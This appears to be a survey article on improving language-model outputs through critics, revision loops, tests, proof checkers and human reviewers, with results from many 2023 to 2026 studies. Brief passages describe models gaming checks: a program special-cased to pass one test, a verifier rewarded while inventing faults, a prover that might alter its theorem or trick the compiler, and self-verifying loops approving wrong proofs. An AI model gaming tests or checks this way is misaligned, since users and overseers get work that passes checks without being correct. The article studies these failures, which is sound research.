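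On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the programs revised with the trained critic's advice exceeded the time limit, compared with 10.5% of first drafts. The trained critic also prompted larger rewrites than self-review did. The average similarity between draft and revision was 0.31 with the critic and 0.48 with self-review, where 1 means the programs are identical. The critic may therefore help partly by getting the generator to abandon a bad draft, which fits the finding that models do worse when they stay close to one.

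### Rewarding a critique for the revisions people or judges prefer

Dialogue and summaries have no tests to pass. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, replaced the tests with a judge model in a method called RCO. The original generator revises its draft M times using the same critique, and the judge compares each revision with the draft. The reward, which they call "critique utility", is

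CU(c) = (s₁ + … + s_M)/M,

where c here stands for the critique and sⱼ is 1 if the judge prefers revision j, ½ for a tie and 0 if it prefers the draft. If three of five revisions are better, one ties and one is worse, the critique scores 0.7. Training moves the critic towards a new distribution in which each critique's probability is proportional to

p(c) · exp(CU(c)/β).

Here p(c) is the critique's probability before training, and β controls how far the critic may change. For example, with β = 0.2, the probability of a critique with utility 0.8 increases by a factor of e², or about 7.4, relative to that of a critique with utility 0.4.

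Yu and colleagues trained five critics with 7 to 13 billion parameters and tested them on drafts from five Llama models. With Llama-3-8B as the critic, training raised average utility from 75.8% to 84.3%, just above the 82.2% of the untrained Llama-3-70B. The trained Llama-2-7B critic also beat the untrained Llama-2-70B, 81.1% to 72.4%.

These scores come from GPT-4's preferences. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the small critic's advantage over the large one mostly disappears. After revision, accuracy on competition mathematics was 25.4% with the untrained 8B critic, 32.3% with the trained 8B critic and 36.9% with the untrained 70B one. On school mathematics, the figures were 58.1%, 71.0% and 76.1%. Training improved the small critic, but the large one was still better at mathematics.

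The researchers also trained critics on direct judgements of which of two critiques was better, but this worked less well. With Llama-3-8B, it lowered accuracy on competition mathematics from 25.4% to 21.9%. In the human evaluation, people preferred these critiques to those of the untrained models, but the revisions they led to were no better. RCO showed a similar mismatch on programming tasks, where evaluators preferred its critiques to those of Llama-3-70B by 37.5 points but preferred the resulting programs by only 2.5. A weak reviser may need one specific instruction rather than the thorough analysis that people tend to reward.

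### Rewarding the whole exchange

A reward based only on the revision can credit the critic for improvements it didn't cause, because a capable reviser may ignore a poor critique and improve the draft anyway. Kim and colleagues, who carried out the critic and reviser swaps on WritingBench, addressed this with a reward called TAISCORE. A judge model reads the task, draft, critique and revision together. It assesses whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser acted on it, whether that aspect improved, and whether the result still fits the task. It then gives a single score from 1 to 10, which is used as the reward.

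The researchers trained a Qwen3-8B critic for a Qwen3-8B generator and reviser, using four critiques per draft. For comparison, they trained other copies of the critic, rewarding some only for better revisions and others for critiques judged good in isolation. The untrained critic was gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. The table shows the gain from one revision on a 100-point scale. The last column gives Qwen3-8B's score without any critique after the researchers trained it to prefer successful revisions to its first drafts. Before that training, it scored 72.3.

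| Critic | Reward | Gain from one revision | Score after training the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | None | +1.5 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Critique quality | +1.9 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Better revision | +2.1 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | TAISCORE | +2.8 | 76.0 |

Rewriting alone added 1.0 point. On top of that, comments added only 0.5 points when they came from the large untrained critic and 1.8 when they came from the trained critic. The differences in the last column are smaller, but human judges noticed them. On 49 prompts with a majority verdict, the judges preferred the generator trained with the TAISCORE critic's help 35 times and the one trained with the large critic's help 7 times.

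The 8B critic surpassed gpt-oss-120B with that model's help, because gpt-oss-120B was also the judge that supplied the reward. The larger model could recognise a useful exchange when it saw the revision, but that didn't make it good at writing critiques for this reviser. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the same exchanges and agreed with gpt-oss-120B on 78% of the pairs that both models ranked, so the reward doesn't just reflect one model's preferences.

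Critics trained this way become specialised to one generator, and they lose their advantage over a much larger critic when used with a different one. Kim and colleagues trained two more Qwen3-8B critics, one for the smaller Qwen3-4B and one for Llama-3.2-3B, and used them to help train Qwen3-8B. The generator scored 75.1 with the first and 74.6 with the second, compared with 76.0 with its own critic and 75.4 with the untrained gpt-oss-120B.

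A critic can also fall out of date, because the generator changes as it trains. Kim and colleagues alternated between training the critic and the generator for three rounds, keeping the total number of examples the same. The final score rose from 76.0 to 76.7, and human judges preferred the result to single-stage training by 36 to 5, with 8 ties.

### Teaching the generator to do without its critic

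Training on successful revisions lets a generator absorb some of the critic's feedback. Jin and colleagues propose a more direct method called on-policy critique distillation. The strong model answers a question, and the weak critic comments on the answer. At each token of that answer, the strong model then learns to give the same probabilities without the critique as it gives when it can see the critique. For example, if a comment about a word limit makes the model less likely to continue a long sentence, the model learns to be less likely to continue it even without the comment.

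The method filters critiques instead of rewarding the critic. It keeps a critique if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness. The first condition requires reliable answers for the training questions, so the method doesn't yet solve the problem that motivates it, supervising a model on tasks that the supervisor can't judge. The filter also accepts critiques of drafts that were already correct, provided the revised answers are still correct.

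On IFEval, Phi-4's average score over eight attempts rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%, most of the way to the 72.1% it reached with the critic present, and was still at that level when training ended. On held-out GPQA questions, Qwen3-4B rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes through the data but fell back to 39.3% by the tenth. Jin and colleagues report the peak, which they selected using the same 121 questions they scored it on. The lasting gain on GPQA is about one point, so the evidence for the method comes almost entirely from instruction following.

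### Training generator, critic and reviser together

In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) jointly trained one Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters to write, criticise and revise interactive web pages. In their system, WebLoop, a program operates each page in a browser and checks whether it meets its requirements. The critic sees only the requirements and the page's code, not the browser results.

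The generator and reviser earn rewards for working pages. The critic's reward has two parts. The first is

D = (share of failed requirements it marks as failed) + (share of met requirements it marks as met) − 1.

The first part of the critic's reward, D, is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, applied to requirements, so a critic that marks everything as failed scores zero. The second part, H, is the average browser score of three revisions based on the critique, minus the draft's score. The reward is D alone for the first 15 updates and H + 0.2D after that. Meng and colleagues delay H because it depends on the reviser as well as the critic, so it is an unreliable signal until the critic can recognise faults.

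In one successful case, the critic identified two bugs in a voting page: it displayed the results before the user had voted, and a missing identifier prevented the count from updating. The reviser fixed both. In one failure, the critic flagged a message-selection feature that already worked, because it misidentified the code that controlled the visible marker.

The table compares different ways of training on two benchmarks. All scores are for the final page.

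| What the researchers trained | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, one draft | 30.2 | 23.5% |
| Nothing, full loop | 32.8 | 31.1% |
| Generator and reviser, no critique | 40.0 | 26.7% |
| Generator first, then critic and reviser | 40.1 | 36.1% |
| All roles, critic earns D only | 40.5 | 33.2% |
| All roles, critic earns H only | 38.0 | 34.6% |
| All roles, critic earns both from the start | 39.5 | 33.2% |
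| All roles, D first and then both | 41.5 | 38.9% |

How much the critic adds depends heavily on the benchmark. The full method scored 12 points higher than training without critiques on WebGen-Bench, but only 1.5 points higher on WebRise. A critic rewarded only for better revisions left WebRise scores below those of a loop without critique. This is a reason for caution about rewarding critics for outcomes alone, although Xie and colleagues did so successfully after a stage of imitation.

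Training only the critic did little to improve results. Meng and colleagues adapted an earlier method that leaves the generator and reviser fixed. It scored 33.8 on WebRise, one point above the untrained loop, and 28.5% on WebGen-Bench, nearly three points below it.

To separate the roles' contributions, the researchers saved copies of the model after 20, 30 and 45 updates and tested generators and critics from these stages in different combinations. Final pages on WebRise improved when either the generator or the critic came from a later stage and the other stayed the same. The score rose from 38.4 when both came from update 20 to 41.5 when both came from update 45, and neither role's progress explains the whole gain. However, the reviser always came from the same stage as the generator, so some of the improvement credited to better drafts may be due to better revision.

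## Tests, tools and proof checkers in place of a reviewer

The critics described so far could all misjudge a draft, even those trained with rewards from tests or, in WebLoop, a browser. An external check avoids this problem for whatever it covers. If the loop stops as soon as a draft passes, later revisions can't spoil that draft. Measured by the check alone, more attempts can then only help, as with the perfect verifier described earlier.

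But a check may also pass work that its users would reject. Suppose each attempt at a task has a probability g of producing acceptable work that passes, and a probability h of producing unacceptable work that passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a pass within k attempts is

1 − (1 − g − h)^k,

and the share of passing drafts that are acceptable is g/(g + h), however large k is. With h at 5%, that share is 91% on an easy task where g is 50%, but only 29% on a hard one where g is 2%. After 20 attempts at the hard task, the loop has a 77% chance of a pass and a 22% chance of acceptable work. A pass is therefore weakest as evidence on hard tasks, which are the ones that need the most attempts.

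### Running code until the tests pass

A loop driven by tests works as follows.

1. The model writes a program.
2. A computer runs the program on inputs whose correct outputs are known.
3. If every output is correct, the loop stops and returns the program.
4. Otherwise the model receives the program and the failure message, and writes a new version.
5. The loop returns to step 2 until it reaches its limit on rounds.

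Suppose the task is to remove the odd numbers from a list, and the draft program goes through the list deleting each odd number as it finds it. It correctly turns 1, 2, 3, 4 into 2, 4. But it turns 1, 3, 4 into 3, 4, because deleting the 1 moves the 3 into a position the program has already passed. If the first list were the only test, the loop would stop at this faulty program. Testing the second list as well would show the model that the answer should have been 4 alone, but the model would still have to work out why the 3 was not deleted. It could also pass the test by adding a special case for that one list, which would leave the fault in place.

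Using tests and tools in place of a reviewer became common in 2023. In *CRITIC* (2023), a model writes an answer, critiques it with the help of outside tools, and revises until the critique indicates that the answer is correct or the rounds run out. Self-Debug, a 2023 method for fixing programs, adds test results and records of the program's execution to the prompt. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) distinguish loops that stop on a judgement of quality from those that stop when an outside check passes. CRITIC falls between the two because the model still has to interpret what the tools return.

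Most of the gain from repeated repair comes in the early rounds. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) tested seven models over four rounds of repair on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The first repair raised pass rates by 2.4 to 9.8 points. The smallest gain was for a Qwen3 model that already passed most of the tests, and the largest was for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the models gained nothing in the fourth round. Developers have adjusted to this pattern. For example, the code-editing system described in *SAFEdit* (2026) runs real tests and caps its loop at three rounds.

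These gains don't show that the failure messages helped, because a fresh attempt might also have passed. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) separated the effect of feedback from that of retrying in code models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, allowing up to eight attempts. Real test feedback beat an uninformative placebo message by 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points, none of them statistically significant differences. In the two smaller models, seeing the failed program with the placebo lowered the pass rate by 6 to 7 points compared with starting again without it. In the largest model, reflecting on the failure gained a non-significant 0.8 points over fresh attempts and used 2.5 times as many output tokens. The tests were useful to these models only for recognising a program that worked.

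An external check removes the need for a competent reviewer, but the generator and reviser must still be competent. If the generator never writes a working program and the reviser can't repair a broken one, the loop will run to its limit and fail. Revision will do better than fresh attempts only if the reviser also understands the failure message, as the frontier models that Yen and colleagues tested often did.

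Someone also has to supply the tests. When a model writes both the program and its tests, one misunderstanding can affect both, and running the tests doesn't solve this problem of shared errors. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes such tests as noisy and tied to the wrong code that the model wrote alongside them.

### Code that passes and code that people accept

*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (METR, 2026) measured the gap between passing tests and being acceptable to maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used patches (proposed code changes) for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems reported to open-source software projects. The benchmark runs tests on each patch. METR asked four maintainers to review 296 patches by five models released between 2024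 and late 2025. All but 31 of the patches had passed the tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so some rejections reflect differences of opinion. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' review than under the tests, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

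Many of the rejected patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem, even though they passed every test. A loop that stopped as soon as the tests passed would have returned all of them. METR points out that the models had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human contributor would, and that better prompting might fix many of the problems. The study covers only three projects, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. The gap may well have changed, but the tests still don't measure style or effects on code they never run.

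Tests can also reject good work. The maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports much less reliable tests in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. After an audit by models and software engineers, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected programs that met all the instructions. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete solutions. The engineers chose insufficient checking as the main fault for 9.4% of all tasks.

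When a test is overly strict, it is no longer true that more attempts can only help. A correct program fails, the model changes it to pass, and the new version may be worse for the user. The benchmark would count the change as a successful repair.

Tests also protect a program only if the loop acts on the results. In *CodeChat-Eval*, Guo, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2026) had eight models write 542 short programs and then revise each one up to nine times. The requested revisions concerned style, structure or method, such as avoiding recursion, and should not have changed the program's behaviour. The researchers ran tests after every revision but didn't show the models the results. Correctness fell by 19.2% for GPT-5 Nano, the least affected model, and by 69.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. If these falls are relative to initial correctness, they amount to net losses of about 2% and 12% per revision.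 Running the tests after each change and restoring the previous version after a failure would have prevented the losses on this measure, but would have left some requests unfulfilled.

### Proofs that a model judges

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language, which a computer can't run. Several systems therefore use a model as the verifier and try to make its verdicts reliable by having it check each proof several times.

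*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) uses a single model in every role. The model drafts a solution, then improves it with a second budget of reasoning tokens. As verifier, it writes a report that separates critical errors from gaps in the justification, and it is instructed not to fix either. An optional step removes mistaken complaints from the report before the model revises the solution. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes five checks in a row and rejects one whose serious faults persist.

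The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 in all the roles. All three models failed on the sixth, which involves covering a grid with tiles. Gemini's proof assumed that each tile lies entirely to the left or right of the uncovered squares, but a tile can span both regions.

Five passes are strong evidence only if the checks are independent. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) cite a test in which Huang and Yang's pipeline approved its own solutions to 28 of 30 olympiad-style problems, although most of those solutions were completely wrong. The same model had written, revised and checked them, and each revision removed the faults that this verifier could detect. Dang and colleagues call this a "cognitive well", because the loop settles on a wrong proof whose errors it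 can't detect.

Their own run of the pipeline produced only one wrongly approved solution, so the failure rate is uncertain. In that solution, the generator stated openly that the work was incomplete, proved two partial results, and admitted that it could not prove the final step. The generator's instructions encourage honest partial results, while the verifier's instructions are to check whether each step is justified. The verifier approved the solution five times, and every step in it may well have been justified.

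Dang and colleagues' pipeline is designed to escape such wells by testing doubtful claims separately. It picks out an unproved claim that a stalled proof depends on, then has fresh copies of the model try to prove it and to disprove it, without seeing the rest of the proof. A disproof gives the generator a reason to abandon its approach. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the pipeline scored 55% on the 30 problems. A plain loop of solving and grading scored 34.3%, even when its budget for each problem was as large as what the full pipeline had used on its hardest one.

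Their results also show when a strict verifier is worth having. The table converts their error rates on 1,000 graded proofs into detection and false alarm rates, counting a proof as sound if human graders gave it at least six points out of seven.

| Grader | Flawed proofs flagged (d) | Sound proofs flagged (a) | d/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict grader | 82.8% | 26.1% | 3.2 |
| Strict grader, shown three other attempts | 73.1% | 8.8% | 8.3 |
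| Benchmark's grader, shown a reference solution | 68.3% | 6.2% | 11.0 |

The strict grader has the worst d/a ratio of the three, yet it worked better in the pipeline than the version that saw other attempts. The earlier break-even condition assumes that a revision replaces the draft, but this pipeline keeps its earlier proofs and returns the best one. A false alarm therefore mostly just adds another round, while a missed error can end the search with a wrong proof.

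In DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues trained the verifier instead of relying on prompts. At first they rewarded it for matching human experts' scores for proofs. A verifier can earn that reward by correctly giving a flawed proof a low score but inventing the faults, so they added a "meta-verifier", a model that checks whether the reported faults are real. The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the accuracy of the verifier's scores didn't change.

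The system's large search keeps the 64 best proofs in each round and pairs each with eight reviews, favouring reviews that found faults. It stops early only if a proof passes all 64 of its checks. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64, and on the other problems the model usually identified real faults in its own work. These results are much better than those Dang and colleagues cite for five checks, but they come from only 24 competition problems. Shao and colleagues didn't compare the search with generating the same number of fresh proofs.

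Google DeepMind's Aletheia separates checking from drafting for a similar reason. Feng and colleagues found that the model could find flaws it had missed while drafting if it checked the finished solution separately from the reasoning that produced it. They suggest that a long line of reasoning may make a wrong solution look better supported than it is.

The next table compares these systems with simpler uses of the same models.

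| System and test | With the system | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Yang, IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems with each of three models | 21% to 38%, choosing the best of 32 attempts |
| Huang and Yang, 2025 university competition | 94.5% | 57.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone |
| Dang and colleagues, 30 olympiad-style problems | 55% | 34.3%, plain loop with a large token budget |
| Aletheia, 13 problems it had solved | 13 | 8, same base model with twice the computation |

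None of these comparisons is entirely fair. Huang and Yang ran their pipeline repeatedly and didn't match its computation to that of the 32 attempts. Feng and colleagues chose the 13 problems because Aletheia had solved them, which guaranteed it a perfect score and left out any problem that only the simpler method could solve. In a less one-sided test, they gave the simpler method the prompts behind five research papers to which their models had contributed. With similar computation, it did as well or nearly as well on three of them. Dang and colleagues' result is the most informative, but it measures the value of testing claims separately, not the value of having a verifier at all.

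A model's approval can be weak evidence of correctness when the problems are hard, as Aletheia's record on open problems shows. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran it on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as unsolved. It returned 212 answers. Human mathematicians could definitely mark 200 of them right or wrong, and found 137 fundamentally flawed. A newer version of Aletheia answered 29 of the 30 olympiad-style problems and scored 96% on those. Part of the difference is due to the newer model, and part to the ratio g/(g + h). Correct solutions to open problems are rare, so even a verifier that rejects most wrong answers will pass more wrong ones than right ones.

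The newer versions did better on research problems too. On FirstProof, a set of ten unpublished results from mathematicians' own work, two runs with different base models each answered the same six problems and left the other four blank. Experts judged four answers correct in one run and five in the other. Taking the better answer to each problem gives six correct out of six, though experts disagreed about one of them, and choosing the better answers required experts.

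### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. It represents each theorem as a type, roughly a specification, and each proof as code that must fit that type. A small program called the kernel checks the fit mechanically, so a proof can't pass just by sounding persuasive.

In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) built a simple loop in which a model writes a proof, Lean compiles it, and any error messages go back to the model for up to 50 rounds. The model can mark a gap with the placeholder "sorry" and fill it later, and it keeps notes on what has failed. Once a proof compiles without gaps, a second model checks that the first hasn't altered the theorem or used a programming trick to get past the compiler.

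On 100 problems from the Putnam competition translated into Lean, the models tested proved only about 5% with 20 independent attempts each. The loop proved far more, and compiler feedback accounted for the largest part of the gain. On the full benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 proved 54.7%. This is the opposite of the result for small code models, probably because both the models and the task differ. A long formal proof rarely compiles at the first attempt, but an error message identifies the faulty part and the model can keep the rest.

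The same experiment shows how much the reviser's competence matters when the check is nearly perfect. The Claude and Gemini models performed about equally when working alone, but in the loop the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models. Gemini 3 Flash and Pro kept trying to load parts of Lean's library that were out of date or didn't exist. This caused 56% of Flash's errors and 33% of Pro's, compared with about 1% or less for the Claude models. The Gemini models did this even though the prompt named the correct version and they could search the library.

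Lean can still reject a valid proof because it limits the number of internal steps it spends on each one, by default to 200,000. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a proof that needed 1.6 million steps until the system split it into smaller lemmas, which reduced the count to 250,000. Translating a proof into Lean is a more common obstacle. *OpenProver* (2026) describes a system that first finds a proof in ordinary language and then writes it in Lean, returning to the original if the errors expose a flaw. The paper notes that the translation is often harder than finding the proof.

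The remaining weakness is the statement of the theorem. *AIProver* (2026), on translating research mathematics into Lean, uses Lean to check that the code fits the formal theorem and contains no placeholders, but a judge has to decide whether the formal theorem is faithful to the original. A small mistake in the formal statement can make a theorem worthless. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so any claim about all natural numbers below 0 is true simply because there are none. The tensor network project also produced proofs that compiled but established a weaker theorem than intended, and its developers relied on review by models and people to catch them.

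The Erdős results suggest how large this problem could be. Of Aletheia's 200 graded answers, 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those solved a problem that Erdős clearly hadn't meant, often a trivial one. A proof checker would have excluded the 137 flawed answers. But if Aletheia had translated its own readings of the problems into Lean, the checker would have accepted the 50 answers to misread problems as well as the 13 meaningful solutions.

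*Turing Agent* describes two recent systems, Danus and Ansatz, that build long arguments from intermediate claims and accept each claim on a model's review, so one wrong approval can undermine every claim that depends on it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which the company presented in May 2026, instead checks every proof by computer. According to Aarhus University, where one of its authors works, it has resolved long-standing open problems without human help. Mathematicians still need to confirm that such a system has proved the intended theorem, but they no longer have to search the proof for errors.

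## People as reviewers, and the comparison with supervising less skilled workers

Most of the writing, analysis and design work that people give to language models has no test or proof checker, so a person has to read the draft and decide what to do with it. This person can be compared to a manager supervising a less skilled employee. A senior lawyer who asks a trainee to draft a contract must explain the deal, read the result, and either fix it or send it back. The lawyer has drafted many such contracts and knows the usual mistakes, so the detection rate d and the repair rate r are both high. However, briefing, checking and rework take up the lawyer's own time.

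### Knowledge hierarchies

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) models this arrangement economically. In the model, production workers learn to handle the common or easy problems and pass the exceptions to specialists. This makes sense when it is hard to work out in advance who can solve which problem.

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a simple version of the model. Each task contains a problem whose difficulty is a random number between 0 and 1. A worker with knowledge z solves every problem up to difficulty z, so z is also the share of problems the worker can solve. The worker takes the rest to a solver with greater knowledge s. Each request uses a fraction h of the solver's working time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. One solver can therefore support

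n = 1/[h(1 − z)]

workers. With z = 0.6 and h = 0.1, that is 25 workers. If s = 0.9, the group completes 22.5 tasks in the time it would take the same 26 people to complete 15.9 separately. But if each request took 90% of the solver's time, the group would complete slightly less than its members could alone. Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimate from data on US lawyers that hierarchies raise the profession's output by at least 30%.

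Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same knowledge. If the agents know about as much as ordinary workers, the most knowledgeable people switch to supervising them. If the agents know as much as the solvers, the least knowledgeable people take their hard problems to an agent. No firm in the model uses AI as both worker and solver, because an AI solver can't answer any problem that an identical AI worker couldn't. Self-review has a milder version of this limitation, since in practice it does fix some errors.

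The model also assumes that workers know when they have failed, so the solver sees only the exceptions and everything else goes out unchecked. But when a language model is wrong, its answer often looks finished. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds such confident errors to the model, along with the time people spend checking and correcting. If the solver in the example also had to spend 5% of their time checking each worker's task, they could support only 11 workers instead of 25, and no more than 20 even if the workers never failed.

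Xu and colleagues assume that people can check answers only within their own area of knowledge. In their model, a firm that automates entry-level work therefore hires fewer but more knowledgeable juniors. As the AI improves, the number of workers per expert first falls and then rises. These are theoretical predictions, but they show why a better AI doesn't immediately reduce the need for expert reviewers.

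### An assistant with no memory

The effort of briefing a model helps explain why a capable one can be of little use. In *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, the essayist Gwern proposes asking whether you could give the task to an intelligent person who worked for free but had amnesia and could communicate only by email. If you couldn't, the model's lack of intelligence can't be the main obstacle.

Gwern's example is a short essay arguing that cats bite people who are petting them because the hand triggers their instinct to hunt small prey. Gwern valued the essay at about $100 and the advice several 2024 models gave on it at less than 5% of that. The models probably had all the facts, but not Gwern's notes, examples, writing style or page format. Supplying these for each essay would have taken more effort than it saved. Gwern would have paid the full $100 for a system that already had them and could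 turn a one-sentence idea into a finished passage in the right place.

Engineers described the same obstacle in a study by Anthropic (2025) of how its staff use its model Claude. One called it the "cold start problem". Claude starts without the engineer's knowledge of how the team's code works, and it can be quicker for the engineer to do the job than to write that knowledge down.

The test is more useful for explaining disappointing results than for ruling tasks out. An assistant who works by email may take a day to reply, so few people would send one a single sentence to check or ask for ten versions of a paragraph. A model can do either task in seconds. Tools that read and edit a user's files can now also supply much of the context that Gwern had to paste into a chat window.

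### Where the comparison fails

A manager who explains a mistake to a trainee also improves the trainee's later drafts. Feedback to a model usually improves only the current draft, unless someone saves it as a standing instruction or uses it for training. The person reviewing can still learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI and found that most overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their decisions had been right. It found tentative evidence of better results in the studies that gave this feedback.

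Managers also extrapolate from a trainee's work, and can usually trust one who drafts a difficult clause well to draft an easy one. Models are less predictable, because they may be far better than the reviewer at one part of a task and worse at another. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) studies how this unevenness affects the problems that reach a person. In the paper's setup, the AI tries each problem first and refers those it can't solve to a person, who spends as much time on each as on a new problem.

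Suppose an AI refers the problems it can't solve to a person. Out of 100 problems, both can solve 30, only the person can solve 20, only the AI can solve 40, and neither can solve 10. The person would solve 50% of the problems alone, but solves 20 of the 30 that the AI refers, or 67%. The person's time is more productive because the AI has removed 40 problems that the person couldn't solve. If the AI could solve only 10 of the problems that the person can't, leaving 40 that neither could solve, the person would solve 20 of 60 referrals, or 33%.

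Improving the AI can also raise the person's success rate on the problems it refers. In the first case, suppose the AI learns to solve four of the 20 problems that only the person could solve and six of the 10 that neither could. The person now solves 16 of 20 referrals, or 80%. But this calculation again assumes that the AI detects its failures. Someone reviewing finished drafts has to identify which ones fall in the model's weak areas. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes this as a separate skill. A radiologist who knows which conditions an AI reads well can delegate those scans and concentrate on the others.

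Models also draft faster than trainees, so review takes up a larger share of the total time. An hour of checking adds little to the three days a trainee might spend on a draft, but it is most of the total when a model drafts in three minutes. Some of Anthropic's staff spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code and work out how it functioned. But a reviewer can more easily reject a model's bad draft and ask for another instead of repairing it, because no one loses a week's work.

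A low error rate can also make reviewers less careful. Reviewers who find a fault in one draft in two hundred, rather than one in five, have less reason to read closely and may start approving drafts unread. Cachon, a researcher quoted by Wharton, argues that motivating people to inspect AI output carefully gets more expensive as the AI improves.

Finally, a trainee who doesn't understand a topic often writes about it awkwardly, so the reviewer knows to check it, but a model can write fluently about something it has got wrong. *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026), which describes a system for developing economic theory, identifies two errors that can't be seen in a finished paper. The model may choose an unsuitable type of theory, or it may assume in a proof, without saying so, that a quantity is positive or negative. A reviewer can see them only while the model is making the choice and the alternatives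 are still visible. The system therefore relies on human judgement at the points where reversing a decision later would take the most work. A person reviewing an ordinary report could do something similar by checking the outline and main assumptions before the model writes the draft.

### When the model is better at the task

If the model is more skilled than the person reviewing its work, the person is more like a client reviewing an architect's plans than like a manager. The client may be unable to check whether a beam will hold, but knows how many people will live in the house and what they can afford. Similarly, someone who can't program can see that a booking page charges for the wrong night.

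A reviewer's knowledge of what the work is for can be decisive, as it was for the Erdős problems that Aletheia misread. In tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the users whose complaints helped Gemini 3 Flash didn't need to be better than the model at the task, because they knew what they had wanted. But reviews by the people who requested the work catch only some kinds of error, and more rounds won't catch the rest.

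An expert can also help by suspecting where a flaw is. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), an economist asked models to check published proofs that contained errors. The best model constructed a valid counterexample in one case and a better proof in another. But whenever it checked a 1985 paper by Jean Tirole, it first responded that the proof was correct. The economist concludes that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw, but can't yet reliably replace the person who suspects where it is. That person needed considerable expertise, so the result is little evidence of what a novice could contribute. Newer models may also find more flaws without help.

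*Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that high-stakes work would need human approval even if AI could check itself perfectly, because someone must understand the content and accept responsibility for using it. Requiring approval for this reason doesn't in itself make the work more accurate. A less skilled reviewer may not understand the work, in which case their approval establishes who is responsible but does little to prevent mistakes.

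### Who has to be stronger for the pair to gain

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It uses Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The pair did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

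One experiment illustrates the difference with two tasks on which the AI was equally accurate. People saw the AI's prediction before making the final decision.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

If we treat the AI's prediction as a draft that people revise, they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors on the bird photographs to raise accuracy from 73% to 90%. On the hotel reviews, they must have changed at least 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. These results fit that explanation, but the meta-analysis doesn't test it directly.

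The overall loss may be slightly exaggerated. The "better of the two" is whichever scored higher, so chance tends to inflate its score, especially when people and AI are closely matched. This can't explain the large difference between the cases where people were stronger and the cases where the AI was stronger.

The findings also apply only partly to reviewing drafts. About 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose among fixed options, and on these the pairs did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). On tasks that involved creating something, which are closer to writing and revising, the pairs did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.19). That gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was.

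Most of these experiments predate widespread use of language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report an update limited to generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Among the 171 results that also included a score for AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). AI helped people most when it was stronger than they were. The paper relates relative strength only to this gain over people alone, so it doesn't confirm that a stronger person working with a weaker AI still outperforms either alone.

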